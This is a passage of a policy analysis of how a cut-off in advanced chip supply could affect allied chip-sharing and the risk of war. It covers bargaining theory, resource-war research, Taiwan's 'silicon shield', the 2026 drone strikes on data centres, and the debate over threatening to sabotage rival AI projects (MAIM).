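Sharing chips by past use suits the designer and the customer. The memory maker, however, would give up 120,000 chips, and its government would have to explain to voters why three-quarters of its fabs' output was going abroad. The memory maker would leave the sharing arrangement if it could then keep its output. Under the chipmaking rule, the designer would want to leave, since it would give up a third of what its fabs produce. Under the rule based on military need, the memory maker would still give up 60,000 chips.

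No other formula would solve this problem, because the two countries with fabs make all 400,000 chips. Any chips the toolmaker or the customer receives must come from one of them.

The main reason to stay in the scheme is that neither country with fabs can make many finished chips alone. The designer might finish only 80,000 chips without the memory maker's stacks, and the memory maker might finish only 40,000 without the designer's chip designs and software. On those numbers, both would do at least as well inside the scheme as outside it under all three rules, although the memory maker would do no better by staying if chips were shared according to past use. The scheme would therefore be more stable if every member believed that leaving meant losing the others' supplies. Losing those supplies would take time to affect a departing country that had stocks of parts.

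Allocating chips by military need seems the most likely compromise between the designer, the memory maker and the customer, because it gives each of them its second-best result. But it gives the toolmaker its worst result, so the toolmaker could leave the scheme and offer to service the memory maker's machines in exchange for, say, 50,000 chips. To prevent that, the designer might give the toolmaker 20,000 chips and the memory maker might give it another 10,000. This would raise the toolmaker's share from 12,000 to 42,000 and leave the designer with 220,000 and the memory maker with 90,000.

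The customer has less to bargain with. Under the chipmaking rule, it would receive about 5 per cent of its normal supply, so it would have little reason to obey the scheme's other rules, such as a ban on buying Chinese chips. It could offer military bases, minerals or data-centre sites with plenty of electricity. If the allies wanted none of these, its share would depend on their goodwill.

Governments would also be tempted to manipulate each yardstick. If shares depended on past use, countries would hurry to buy chips before a crisis. The IEA limited this by using consumption over an earlier 12-month period, but AI chip purchases grow so quickly that the choice of months could change a country's share substantially. Governments would exaggerate their military needs, as American agencies did when they requested steel in 1943. A country's contribution to chipmaking also looks much larger if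 the panel measures how much production would stop without that country than if it measures the value of the country's sales.

A producer might join a sharing agreement only if it could opt out later. Norway, which was becoming a large oil exporter, obtained special terms from the International Energy Agency that let it decide whether to share oil in an emergency. A country that makes memory chips could ask for the same terms, but an opt-out for a country that supplies nearly every chip would leave the other members with very little protection.

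The allies could reduce the dispute by sharing installed chips as well as new ones, much as an oil release draws on existing stocks. If production had been tripling every year, the four countries would have about 1.5 million chips in operation when the cut-off began. Giving the customer remote access to 4 per cent of them would provide as much computing as the 60,000 chips it would get under the past-use rule, and could begin within days. The customer might still prefer a smaller number of chips on its own soil, because the lenders could not withdraw them.

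## What research on scarcity and war between states finds

Allies who disagree about how to share scarce chips can walk away from their agreement, while rivals might also use force. Research on the many wars fought on land rich in oil or minerals suggests that scarcity alone rarely leads states to fight. War becomes more likely when a state expects to lose power quickly, or to lose access to something it cannot replace.

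### Why states fight when they could bargain

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war destroys things both sides want. Suppose two countries claim an oil field worth $100 million a year. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and fighting would cost each the equivalent of $10 million a year. Each can then expect $40 million a year from war, so both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each more than $40 million.

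Fearon found two main reasons why sensible governments might still fail to agree. One is that governments know more about their own forces than their rivals do, and have good reason to bluff. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side's chances were about even. Russia therefore refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan could not correct the mistake without giving away its plans. AI could cause similar misjudgements, since few outsiders know what a lab's best unreleased model can do.

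The other reason is a commitment problem, in which states cannot strike a bargain because one of them will later be strong enough to break it. According to Fearon, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect the rival to attack. In 1914, German leaders worried that a more powerful Russia would push harder in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have held it to the promise. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, though it made Germany more willing to risk war.

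States might also fight over a prize that they cannot divide. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that this is another commitment problem. Two states could avoid a war by drawing lots for the prize, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result. Powell also thinks that researchers have relied too much on bluffing and ignorance to explain war. For example, British leaders understood Hitler's aims better in 1939 than in 1938, and this made them less willing to make concessions.

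### When a shift in power makes an attack rational

Powell worked out how large a shift in power has to be to cause a war. In his model, two states divide a prize that pays out every year, and State 1 is about to become stronger. To prevent an attack, State 1 must offer State 2 at least as much as State 2 could get by fighting now. It can give up everything this year. But it cannot credibly promise to accept less in later years than it could then win by force. State 2 therefore prefers to attack if:

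δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Here M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what each state could expect from a war that began in year t, B is the value of the prize over all years, and δ is how much the states value next year's share compared with this year's. The left side measures how much State 1 is about to gain in strength. The right side is what the two states save by keeping the peace.

If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the condition for a preventive attack becomes much simpler:

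Δ(1 − d) > d

Δ is the rise in State 1's chance of winning, and d is the share of the prize that war destroys.

For example, the prize might be worth $100 billion a year, and State 1's chance of winning a war might be about to rise from 40 to 70 per cent. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, State 2 can expect 60 per cent of the remaining $80 billion by fighting now, or $48 billion a year. If State 2 waits, State 1 will be able to expect 70 per cent of that $80 billion by fighting, or $56 billion a year, and will accept no less in a settlement, which leaves State 2 with $44 billion.

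| State 1's chance of winning | Share destroyed by war | State 2 attacks now | State 2 waits | Better choice for State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 40 to 70 per cent | 20 per cent | $48 billion a year | $44 billion a year | Attack |
| Rises from 40 to 60 per cent | 20 per cent | $48 billion a year | $52 billion a year | Wait |
| Rises from 40 to 70 per cent | 30 per cent | $42 billion a year | $51 billion a year | Wait |

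In the first row, both states would get more from a permanent even split than from an immediate war, but State 1 would not keep to the split. State 2 would prefer war even if it were offered the whole $100 billion in the first year, unless it valued a dollar next year at less than about 93 cents today.

Powell's condition does not include scarcity. A chip crisis would make an attack more likely only if it made power shift faster, and it could instead slow the shift. In a shortage, a country shut out of the market by export controls might see its rival's stock of chips triple in a year. If the supply of new chips stopped completely, the gap in hardware would stop widening, but the country with more chips could still pull ahead by using them to develop better models.

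Threats can prevent some large shifts in power. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued that the largest and fastest shifts usually come from deliberate projects, such as nuclear weapons programmes. A rival that can see such a project can threaten war unless the project stops, so fighting is more likely when the project is hard to detect. A lab can hide an improvement in its software much more easily than a giant data centre.

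Bargaining over chips is also difficult because chips are a source of power, so a state that receives some may become strong enough to demand more. Fearon illustrates this problem with the Soviet demand for small Finnish islands in 1939. Finland refused, partly because it expected Stalin to use the islands to press for further concessions, and the Winter War followed.

Fearon later showed that states can avoid war in this situation by making many small concessions, each of which changes the balance of power only slightly. In Powell's version of the model, a single concession has to raise the other side's chance of winning by at least d/(1 − d) to cause a war, where d is the share of the prize that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the chance of winning has to rise by at least 25 percentage points. Hardly any single shipment of chips would raise it that much, unless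 the shipment took a country past a threshold in AI capability.

### When scarcity makes conquest more valuable

*A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2011) models a country that buys an exhaustible resource from another and decides each year whether to arm and invade. An invasion captures part of the remaining stock and destroys the rest.

Scarcity increases the reward for conquest, and so makes invasion more tempting, when the elasticity of demand is below 1. This elasticity is roughly the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent. If it is 0.5, halving the supply quadruples the price, so the remaining half is worth twice as much as the whole used to be. If it is 2, the price rises by only about 41 per cent, and the remaining half is worth about 71 per cent of the old total. For oil, Acemoglu and colleagues cite estimates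 of between 0.01 and 0.1 in the short run, and higher but still below 1 in the long run.

Private sellers can bring a war over a scarce resource closer. Each company ignores how its own sales shrink the remaining stock and make invasion more attractive. If the companies expect an invasion, they sell faster, which brings it forward. The sellers' government can sometimes prevent the war by slowing sales. But the buyer may then have to keep a large army to get good terms from a single powerful seller, and could decide that invading would be cheaper.

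It is unclear whether demand for compute is elastic. Memory prices rose several-fold in 2025 and 2026 while AI companies spent more on memory, which suggests that short-run demand is inelastic. Over longer periods, computing has become cheaper and total spending on it has risen, which suggests that long-run demand is elastic. Neither pattern is good evidence, because demand was also growing for other reasons.

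The model also fits chips badly in other ways. Running a chip does not use it up as burning oil does. An invader might capture very few chips or factories in working order, and if it captured none, a higher price would add nothing to the reward for conquest. The model's selling country also has no use for the resource at home, so an attacker cannot weaken its economy or army by destroying the stock. With chips, weakening the country this way might be the main reason to attack.

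### Fear of being cut off

Researchers have long disagreed about whether trade makes war less likely. Liberals argue that states avoid wars that would interrupt profitable trade, while realists argue that a dependent state may use force to escape its dependence. According to Snyder (2016), *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, considerable evidence supports both views. The political scientist Dale Copeland tried to reconcile them in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), arguing that dependence encourages peace when leaders expect trade to continue but makes them more willing to start a crisis when they expect to lose it. Copeland (2022), *When Trade Leads to War*, discusses the limits of trade as a force for peace with China and Russia.

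Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 is the best-known case that seems to fit this theory. Japan had been fighting a full-scale war in China since 1937 and got about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In July 1941, as Japan moved troops into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets. American officials then refused to release the money Japan needed to buy oil, and Britain and the Netherlands imposed similar restrictions. Japan had enough oil for about two years, or less if it fought a major war. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor and began advancing towards the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia.

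Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended a complete oil embargo. Irvine Anderson argued in 1975 that Roosevelt meant to let some oil through, and that lower officials went further than he planned. Waldo Heinrichs, in *Threshold of War* (1988), thought Roosevelt wanted to keep Japan from attacking the Soviet Union, which Germany had invaded in June 1941. If Anderson is right, a government can provoke a war with an embargo that its leader never clearly chose.

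Scholars also disagree about how much the embargo explains Japan's invasion of the Dutch East Indies. Meierding (2020), in *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars*, treats the invasion as a continuation of Japan's war in China, which created the need for so much oil. Japan could probably have bought oil again if it had withdrawn from China and Indochina, but its army would not accept that. Japan's leaders had therefore helped cause the cut-off they feared.

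Powell's theory offers another explanation. In late 1941, Japan's navy was about 70 per cent as strong as the US Navy, and its planners expected that figure to fall to about 30 per cent by 1944 as new American ships entered service. Japan would therefore have had a reason to fight early even if it could have bought more oil. The embargo still helps explain why Japan attacked that December, because every month of waiting used up fuel. Japan's case suggests that a cut-off can widen an existing war, but it is much weaker evidence that a cut-off would start one between countries at peace.

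In a separate article, Meierding writes that the United States considered seizing Middle Eastern oil in 1975, after the first energy crisis drove up prices. The Ford administration decided against it because the drawbacks were too great. Unlike Japan, the United States had large oil fields of its own and was not fighting a war that depended on imported fuel.

Gartzke praises the wealth of evidence in Copeland's book but finds its theory and methods too ambiguous to support firm conclusions. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) object that Copeland does not trace leaders' expectations to anything an outsider could measure beforehand. They also point out that if trade makes one state more reluctant to fight, its rival may take more risks, so the overall effect of trade on war is hard to predict.

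### Wars over oil and water

The best statistical evidence that oil causes conflict comes from *The Geography of Interstate Resource Wars* (2015), by Francesco Caselli, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner. The paper compares pairs of neighbouring countries since the Second World War by how far their oil fields lay from the border. When only one country in a pair had oil, and the oil was very near the border, armed conflict was more than three times as likely as between neighbours without oil. When the oil was far from the border, the risk was not measurably higher.

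This comparison is useful because geology determines where oil lies, so hostility between two countries is unlikely to explain its location. Governments may still have drawn some borders or looked for oil in some places for political reasons. The study can show that oil within easy reach raises the risk of conflict, but not what leaders wanted. Most armed disputes between states are also much smaller than wars.

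Meierding examined the motives behind 180 conflicts between 1912 and 2010 over territory that contained, or was thought to contain, oil or gas. She found no major war that a state had started simply to get oil. Countries clashed briefly over oil about 20 times, usually without deaths. Oil also influenced campaigns within larger wars, such as Germany's advance into the Caucasus in 1942. Meierding treats Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 as a separate category. Saddam Hussein wanted to end an economic crisis caused by low oil prices and debt, but captured Iraqi records suggest that he also thought the United States had engineered the crisis to remove him.

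Case studies like these can reveal what leaders said to each other, but researchers may read the same records differently. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the invasion of Kuwait to a dispute over an oil field. They also cite the War of the Pacific (1879–84), in which Chile fought Bolivia and Peru over deposits of guano, a valuable fertiliser. Chile's victory increased its treasury by 900 per cent. Meierding's study does not cover that war or the American intervention in Venezuela in 2026, which the encyclopedia article *Oil war* now lists.

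The two studies of oil are compatible. Oil near a border may lead to more clashes without leading to many large wars, because conquering and occupying another country usually costs more than buying its oil. Most importers can also buy from several sellers. A country that lost access to Taiwan's most advanced chips would have far fewer alternatives, so the rarity of oil wars is only moderately reassuring about the risk of war over chips.

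Rivers provide evidence about water, a good that is harder to replace. In *Conflict and Cooperation over International Freshwater Resources*, Yoffe, Wolf and Giordano collected 1,831 events from 1948 to 1999 in which countries cooperated or argued over shared rivers. They scored each event from −7 (a declaration of war) to +7 (a voluntary union of countries).

| Type of event | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
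| Cooperative | 1,228 | 67 per cent |
| Hostile | 507 | 28 per cent |
| Neutral | 96 | 5 per cent |

The cooperative events included 157 treaties. The hostile ones included no declarations of war but 21 cases of extensive military action, all between two countries and nearly all about the quantity of water. More than half of all events were only statements or talks, so the 67 per cent figure is a better guide to how often governments cooperate than to how serious the exceptions are. The count also depends heavily on news reports, which are easier to find for later years, and it excludes attacks in which water was a weapon or a target.

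Yoffe and colleagues found that dry climates and water shortages did not explain much of the conflict over water. Rapid changes, such as a large new dam or the break-up of a country that had controlled a whole river, were a better warning sign, which fits Powell's emphasis on sudden shifts. Treaties seemed to reduce the danger, but a statistical association cannot show that they did, because countries that get on well may sign more of them.

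Reviews of the wider field reach similar conclusions. Turgul (2024) counts more than 650 agreements on shared fresh water since 1948 and describes violence between states over water as the exception. *Do Natural Resources Matter for Interstate and Intrastate Armed Conflict?* (Vally Koubi and colleagues, 2014) found no consistent evidence that scarcity of renewable resources such as water causes armed conflict. It found stronger evidence linking oil to conflict, especially to civil wars.

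### Seizing chips and destroying them

Most of this research is about goods that an invader can capture and use. In 1942, Dutch crews wrecked many of the oil wells and refineries in the East Indies before Japanese troops arrived. Japanese engineers repaired enough of them to bring production back to about three-quarters of its pre-war level in 1943, though American submarines later sank many of the tankers carrying the oil to Japan.

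An army that captured TSMC's fabs would find them much harder to restart than an oil field. The fabs need thousands of experienced engineers, a constant supply of chemicals and regular servicing from ASML and other foreign companies. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the most advanced machines if China invaded Taiwan. Finished chips are easier to carry away, but they lose value quickly as better ones appear, while a captured oil field can produce for decades.

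These differences make a war to seize chips less likely than a war to seize oil, but they don't reduce the likelihood of a war to destroy chip production, since missiles or a long power failure could stop a fab that took years to build. Installed data centres are similarly vulnerable. Research on oil and rivers provides little evidence about such attacks, because few states have gone to war mainly to deprive a rival of a commodity they could not take.

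Powell's simple condition also may not apply to a state that wants only to slow its rival's progress in AI. The condition treats destruction as a loss to both sides, so if war would destroy half of the prize or more, no shift in power could justify an attack. But such a state might count the loss of a fab as a gain, which it would still have to weigh against its losses from war.

### Does Taiwan's chip industry deter an attack?

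Many people have argued that Taiwan's chip industry protects it, an idea known as the silicon shield. China would lose chips that its own economy needs if a war shut down the fabs. The United States needs the same fabs, which gives it another reason to defend the island. In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed strengthening this deterrent by threatening to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded.

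Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that American export controls have weakened the shield, because a country that cannot buy the best AI chips loses less if their production stops. China might even gain, because American labs depend on Taiwan far more than Chinese labs do. They also think the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030, and that an attack would do less damage to American AI once it has. Chinese leaders who believed the United States was about to gain a decisive lead might therefore prefer to act early. This argument combines a commitment problem like the one Powell describes with the fear of exclusion that Copeland describes.

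There are good reasons to doubt that China would attack for this purpose. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves expect politics to matter more to Beijing than AI, and they mention China's weak economy, corruption in its armed forces and the possibility that its leaders think predictions about AI are exaggerated. China also buys large numbers of ordinary chips from Taiwan for phones, cars and other products. Its own fabs rely on foreign machines and parts, which wartime sanctions would probably cut off. An article in War on the Rocks argues that how well a supply chain deters war depends on each country's alternatives to it. China's alternatives have improved but are still poor.

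China could also have a reason to wait. As TSMC's American plants expand, the United States will have less to lose if Taiwan's fabs stop, and may become less willing to fight for the island. If China mainly wants to control Taiwan, it would then face less resistance. Acting early makes more sense if its main aim is to slow American AI, but there is little public evidence that it is.

Washington has not shut China out completely either, and Beijing held back many of the H200s that Washington had approved. This suggests Chinese leaders would rather reduce their dependence than secure every chip they can get. In the long run, this could weaken the shield as much as export controls do, since a self-sufficient China would lose less in a war. But it also makes China less desperate, because a country with a growing chip industry can hope to catch up without fighting. The chip bills before Congress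 threaten that hope, because they would also restrict the machines China needs to make its own chips.

Denying China advanced chips therefore probably removes one reason not to attack Taiwan but leaves the larger ones in place. The risk would be highest if Chinese leaders expected a decisive American lead, saw no way to get enough chips themselves and believed that American labs still depended on Taiwan. A cut-off with another cause, such as an earthquake, would change this calculation. If Taiwan's fabs had already stopped, China could not slow American AI further by attacking them, and the chips already running in American data centres would matter much more.

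## Why a rival's AI clusters could become targets

If new chips stopped arriving, a government that wanted to slow a rival's AI could do lasting damage by attacking the rival's existing clusters. But the cut-off could also stop the rival from building new clusters, which would give the government less reason to attack. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on who still has working chip plants. Iran and Ukraine attacked data centres from the air in 2026, although neither seems to have been trying to slow frontier training.

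### How long a loss would last

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how far an attack would set a country back:

recovery time = chips destroyed ÷ new supply per year

For a country that has 100 units of compute and loses 30, the answer ranges from weeks to never:

| New supply per year | Time to replace 30 units |
|---|---|
| 200 units | 55 days |
| 60 units | 6 months |
| 20 units | 18 months |
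| None | Never |

If 200 units arrive each year, the country reaches each later total 55 days late. If none arrive, it has only 70 units until the cut-off ends, and fewer as chips fail.

An attacker would compare the value of this delay with the cost of causing it. Suppose it values each month of delay at $5 billion and expects retaliation and sanctions to cost it $40 billion. If its rival receives 200 units a year, the delay is worth only about $9 billion to the attacker. The attack pays only if the delay exceeds eight months, which requires the rival to be receiving fewer than 45 units a year. No government could estimate these values so precisely, but whatever the figures, sabotage becomes more rewarding as the rival's supply falls.

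The formula includes only chips. When chips are plentiful, the country might wait longer for new buildings and power connections than for replacement chips, unless it had room in other data centres. It would keep any models it had copied elsewhere, and could resume an interrupted training run from the last saved version.

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes a rivalry in which each country tries to increase its own chips, electricity, water and skilled workers and to reduce its adversary's. The model has no numbers yet, but it suggests that losing some of the scarcest input does the most harm. A country with more chips than it can power could lose some with little effect. If chip supplies were cut off, chips would probably be the scarcest input.

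In October 2026, Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres owned by Yandex, a Russian internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. The sites housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which run on Nvidia A100 chips that Russia cannot easily replace, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk to AI*. An American company could make up for the same loss with a modest order of newer chips. The loss hardly affects the wider competition over AI, because Russia is years behind the United States and China. The immediate effect was mostly to disrupt ordinary services such as email, payments and navigation.

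### Who still has working chip plants

The attacker also has to consider what would happen if it did nothing. In Powell's theory, a state attacks early when power is about to shift sharply against it, but a cut-off that affected both sides equally would stop the shift in hardware.

In the table below, country A starts with 100 units and country B with 50. Without a cut-off, A adds 200 units a year and B, which faces export controls, adds 40. During a cut-off, a country with working plants makes 40 units a year. The figures don't include chip failures.

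| | A after one year | B after one year | A's lead | Time for A to replace 30 lost units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | 300 | 90 | 3.3 to 1 | 55 days |
| Neither country has working plants | 100 | 50 | 2 to 1 | Never |
| Only A has working plants | 140 | 50 | 2.8 to 1 | 9 months |
| Only B has working plants | 100 | 90 | 1.1 to 1 | Never |

Without a cut-off in chip supply, B has good reason to fear A's growth, but attacking A's clusters would achieve little. If neither country can make chips, an attack would do lasting damage, but A's hardware lead would no longer be growing. B would still worry that A could use its larger stock of chips to develop better models.

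A's clusters are probably most at risk when only A has working chip plants, because B is falling behind and an attack would set A back by nine months. When only B has working plants, B can catch up by waiting, so A has a reason to strike early.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider preventive war over artificial general intelligence (AGI) unlikely overall. AGI means AI that can match or exceed people across most intellectual work. They think a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A leading country that had lost its chip plants might be trying to preserve such a monopoly.

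When only one side can make chips, its plants become more valuable targets than its clusters. If a plant makes 40 units a year and takes three years to rebuild, destroying it deprives the owner of 120 units, four times the loss in the earlier example. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also lists chip supply chains alongside data centres among the possible targets of extreme sabotage.

Both sides would probably have some chip production left after losing Taiwan's supply. American chips would still need South Korean memory, so memory plants there could become targets too. Each government would have to guess how many chips the other was making, and if it guessed too high, it might wrongly conclude that it was losing ground.

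### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that threats of sabotage could discourage states from racing for superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that controlled superintelligence alone might be able to dominate every other state, and one that lost control of it might endanger everyone. Rivals could not rely on a state's promises to prevent both outcomes, so they would try to disable its project before it succeeded. A government that expected sabotage would have less reason to start such a project.

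*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to stop a rival's AI project before anyone can use the result. The name comes from the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, although nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. States might begin with spying and hidden sabotage, then turn to open cyberattacks. Physical attacks on data centres would come late, with only wider hostilities after them. Chip plants could also be targets. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) claims that powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI chips for months or years.

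Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the standoff safer by explaining which AI projects would provoke them and by accepting inspections. They also want large data centres built away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They advise against heavily fortifying data centres, because this would be expensive and a rival might see it as a serious escalation.

The case for MAIM, and for attacking any state's data centres, is weaker if superintelligence would not automatically bring such power. CNAS (2026) argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and influence, and might sometimes fail. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the CNAS report as suggesting attacks to stop China from reaching AGI first, and mentions widespread criticism of the idea as reckless.

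### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Deterrence is easier when both sides know what would trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no clear equivalent of a missile launch. A country could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as one trigger. They expect superintelligence to follow months or years later, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that vague threats can work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

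A government that waited until AI research was fully automated would be responding very late, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025). AI systems already do part of this research, so a foreign government might struggle to tell when they had taken over the rest.

Governments would also need to know what their rivals were doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) imagines American officials discovering that China was stockpiling advanced chips and concluding that it was close to superintelligence, when it was preparing a national cloud service. Officials could also miss a real breakthrough. The Chinese lab DeepSeek surprised them in January 2025 with a model whose success came largely from better algorithms.

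Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that inspections would help. MIRI considers the original proposal circular because states would use threats to obtain inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threats. A chip crisis would make false alarms more likely because governments would be stockpiling chips and merging clusters, and a rival could mistake either for a bid for superintelligence.

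Attacks on AI clusters could also escalate. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He fears that mutual threats would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Wildeford and Delaney add that China might accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear war by attacking an American project. Better protection against hacking would not necessarily reduce the danger of escalation, because it could leave states relying on missile threats alone, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns.

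Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence would provoke conflict anyway, and that agreed steps short of war would make that conflict easier to control. This argument is convincing only if governments already expect one side to gain a decisive lead. Mazarr says most reports on Chinese experts suggest that these experts see the competition as more gradual. If that is correct, announcing threats of sabotage could create a danger that does not yet exist.

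Sabotage might only delay an AI project. Wildeford and Delaney note that developers could rebuild data centres or spread training across many sites. MIRI mentions that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that data centres for frontier training are too large and produce too much heat to put underground easily, and that even an imperfect threat would make racing less worthwhile.

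The objection about delay is weaker when chip supplies are cut off, because a developer can rebuild a data centre but may have no chips to put in it. Losing 11 per cent of a country's chips in an attack would matter little if chip output was tripling every year, but if output had stopped, the country would have to manage with the remaining 89 per cent.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that a threat of sabotage might not deter a government, because giving up its AI programme would be about as bad for it as losing the programme in an attack. A cut-off would also weaken this argument. A government that paused frontier training would still have its chips for hospitals, businesses and the armed forces, while one that was attacked might lose them permanently. The threat would therefore be a stronger deterrent, but a rival would also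 be more tempted to carry it out.

### The 2026 strikes on data centres

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A drone that landed nearby damaged a third data centre, in Bahrain (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). These were apparently the first deliberate air attacks on commercial data centres in wartime. AWS said the attacks damaged buildings and disrupted the power supply, and that water used to fight fires caused further damage.

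*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the strikes interrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. Unlike some earlier software faults at Amazon Web Services (AWS), they did not cause a worldwide outage. AWS divides each region into at least three separate zones, so other data centres can usually take over if one fails. If several in the same zone fail, the rest may not have enough capacity.

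In September, AWS said it could not restore data stored only at two of the damaged sites. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or copying data they could still reach. AWS promised to replace the damaged equipment, which is much easier for a company with good access to new servers than it is for Yandex.

Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that the Bahrain strike was deliberate and meant to reveal how such data centres supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". The American military does use AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work. But according to researchers quoted in Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers*, American rules require cloud companies to keep military data in the United States or on Pentagon bases unless they have special authorisation. It is unclear whether the damaged sites were used for any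 military work.

*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the strikes in the Emirates were very probably deliberate. It doubts that Iran knew whether the sites served American or Israeli forces, and suggests that Iran also wanted to frighten investors and disrupt daily life. Georgia Tech raises the possibility that Iran hit the data centres simply because they were easy to hit. Iran fired thousands of missiles and drones at the Emirates and Bahrain, and some of those that got through struck airports and hotels.

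Further threats and attacks followed:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 11 March | An Iranian news agency describes large technology companies' sites in the region as enemy infrastructure |
| 11 March | A missile, apparently American or Israeli, hits a data centre run by Iran's state-owned Bank Sepah in Tehran |
| 31 March | Iranian state media threaten American companies, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia |
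| 1 April | A drone reportedly hits another Amazon data centre in Bahrain |
| 2 April | Iranian state media claim an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai |
| October | Iran's security chief warns that data centres and undersea cables will be targets if fighting resumes |

Data centres are easy to find and hard to protect from the air. Their fences, cameras and guards are meant to stop intruders, not drones. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) treats Iran's strikes on data centres as part of a strategy of answering military strength with economic pain. That strategy may have affected plans for future clusters. The Emirates are reportedly reconsidering their planned ten-square-mile Stargate campus, and insurance in the Gulf has become more expensive.

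There is no good evidence that Iran was trying to slow frontier training. The sites provided general cloud services, and American labs trained their most capable models mainly in the United States. Iran's stated aims concerned the war it was already fighting.

In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, O'Brien (2026) expects governments to treat data centres as legitimate strategic targets from now on, even in conflicts short of war. The strikes of 2026 make this plausible for future wars, but they provide much less evidence about whether one nuclear power would attack another's clusters in peacetime.

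### What would hold an attacker back

Fear of retaliation should restrain a country with fewer chips more than its rival, because an equal exchange of attacks would leave it further behind. If country B, with 50 units of computing power, destroyed 30 of country A's 100 units, and A destroyed 30 of B's in return, A would have 70 units left and B would have 20. A's advantage would grow from 2:1 to 3.5:1, and B could not replace the lost chips while its supply was cut off. B might still attack if it thought it could hide its responsibility, so covert sabotage seems more likely than missile strikes.

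A victim could also respond outside AI, with sanctions or military force. The United States might even threaten a nuclear response if a cyberattack were damaging enough, as its 2018 nuclear policy allowed.

Countries can reduce the damage from any one attack by spreading their chips out. If A had its 100 units in four equal clusters, an attacker would have to hit two of them to destroy at least 30 units. With 20 equal clusters, it would have to hit six. But spreading chips out makes large training runs harder, even with methods such as DiLoCo that reduce communication between sites. It also requires more buildings, staff and power connections.

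Air defences can help too. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, suggested that data centres in the Middle East might need missile defence. In a war, though, cities and military bases would need the same interceptors.

Researchers disagree about whether stronger protection would make war less likely. Mazarr recommends dispersing, hiding and defending clusters, along with a mutual promise not to attack. He draws on the Cold War, when each superpower could retaliate even after a surprise nuclear attack, so neither could gain by striking first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours making AI systems and their infrastructure more resilient, however fast AI progresses. Hendrycks and colleagues would rather leave large AI projects vulnerable, so that any state racing for superintelligence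 would risk attack.

Protecting AI clusters seems the better choice if AI advances gradually, because mistaken attacks are then a greater danger than a sudden bid for dominance. Protection would also be more valuable if chip supplies were cut off, because countries could not replace the chips they lost. But governments would do better to start before a crisis, since a rival that saw its chance to attack disappearing might act before the work was finished. Moving data centres away from cities would save lives in an attack but might make leaders more willing to order one.

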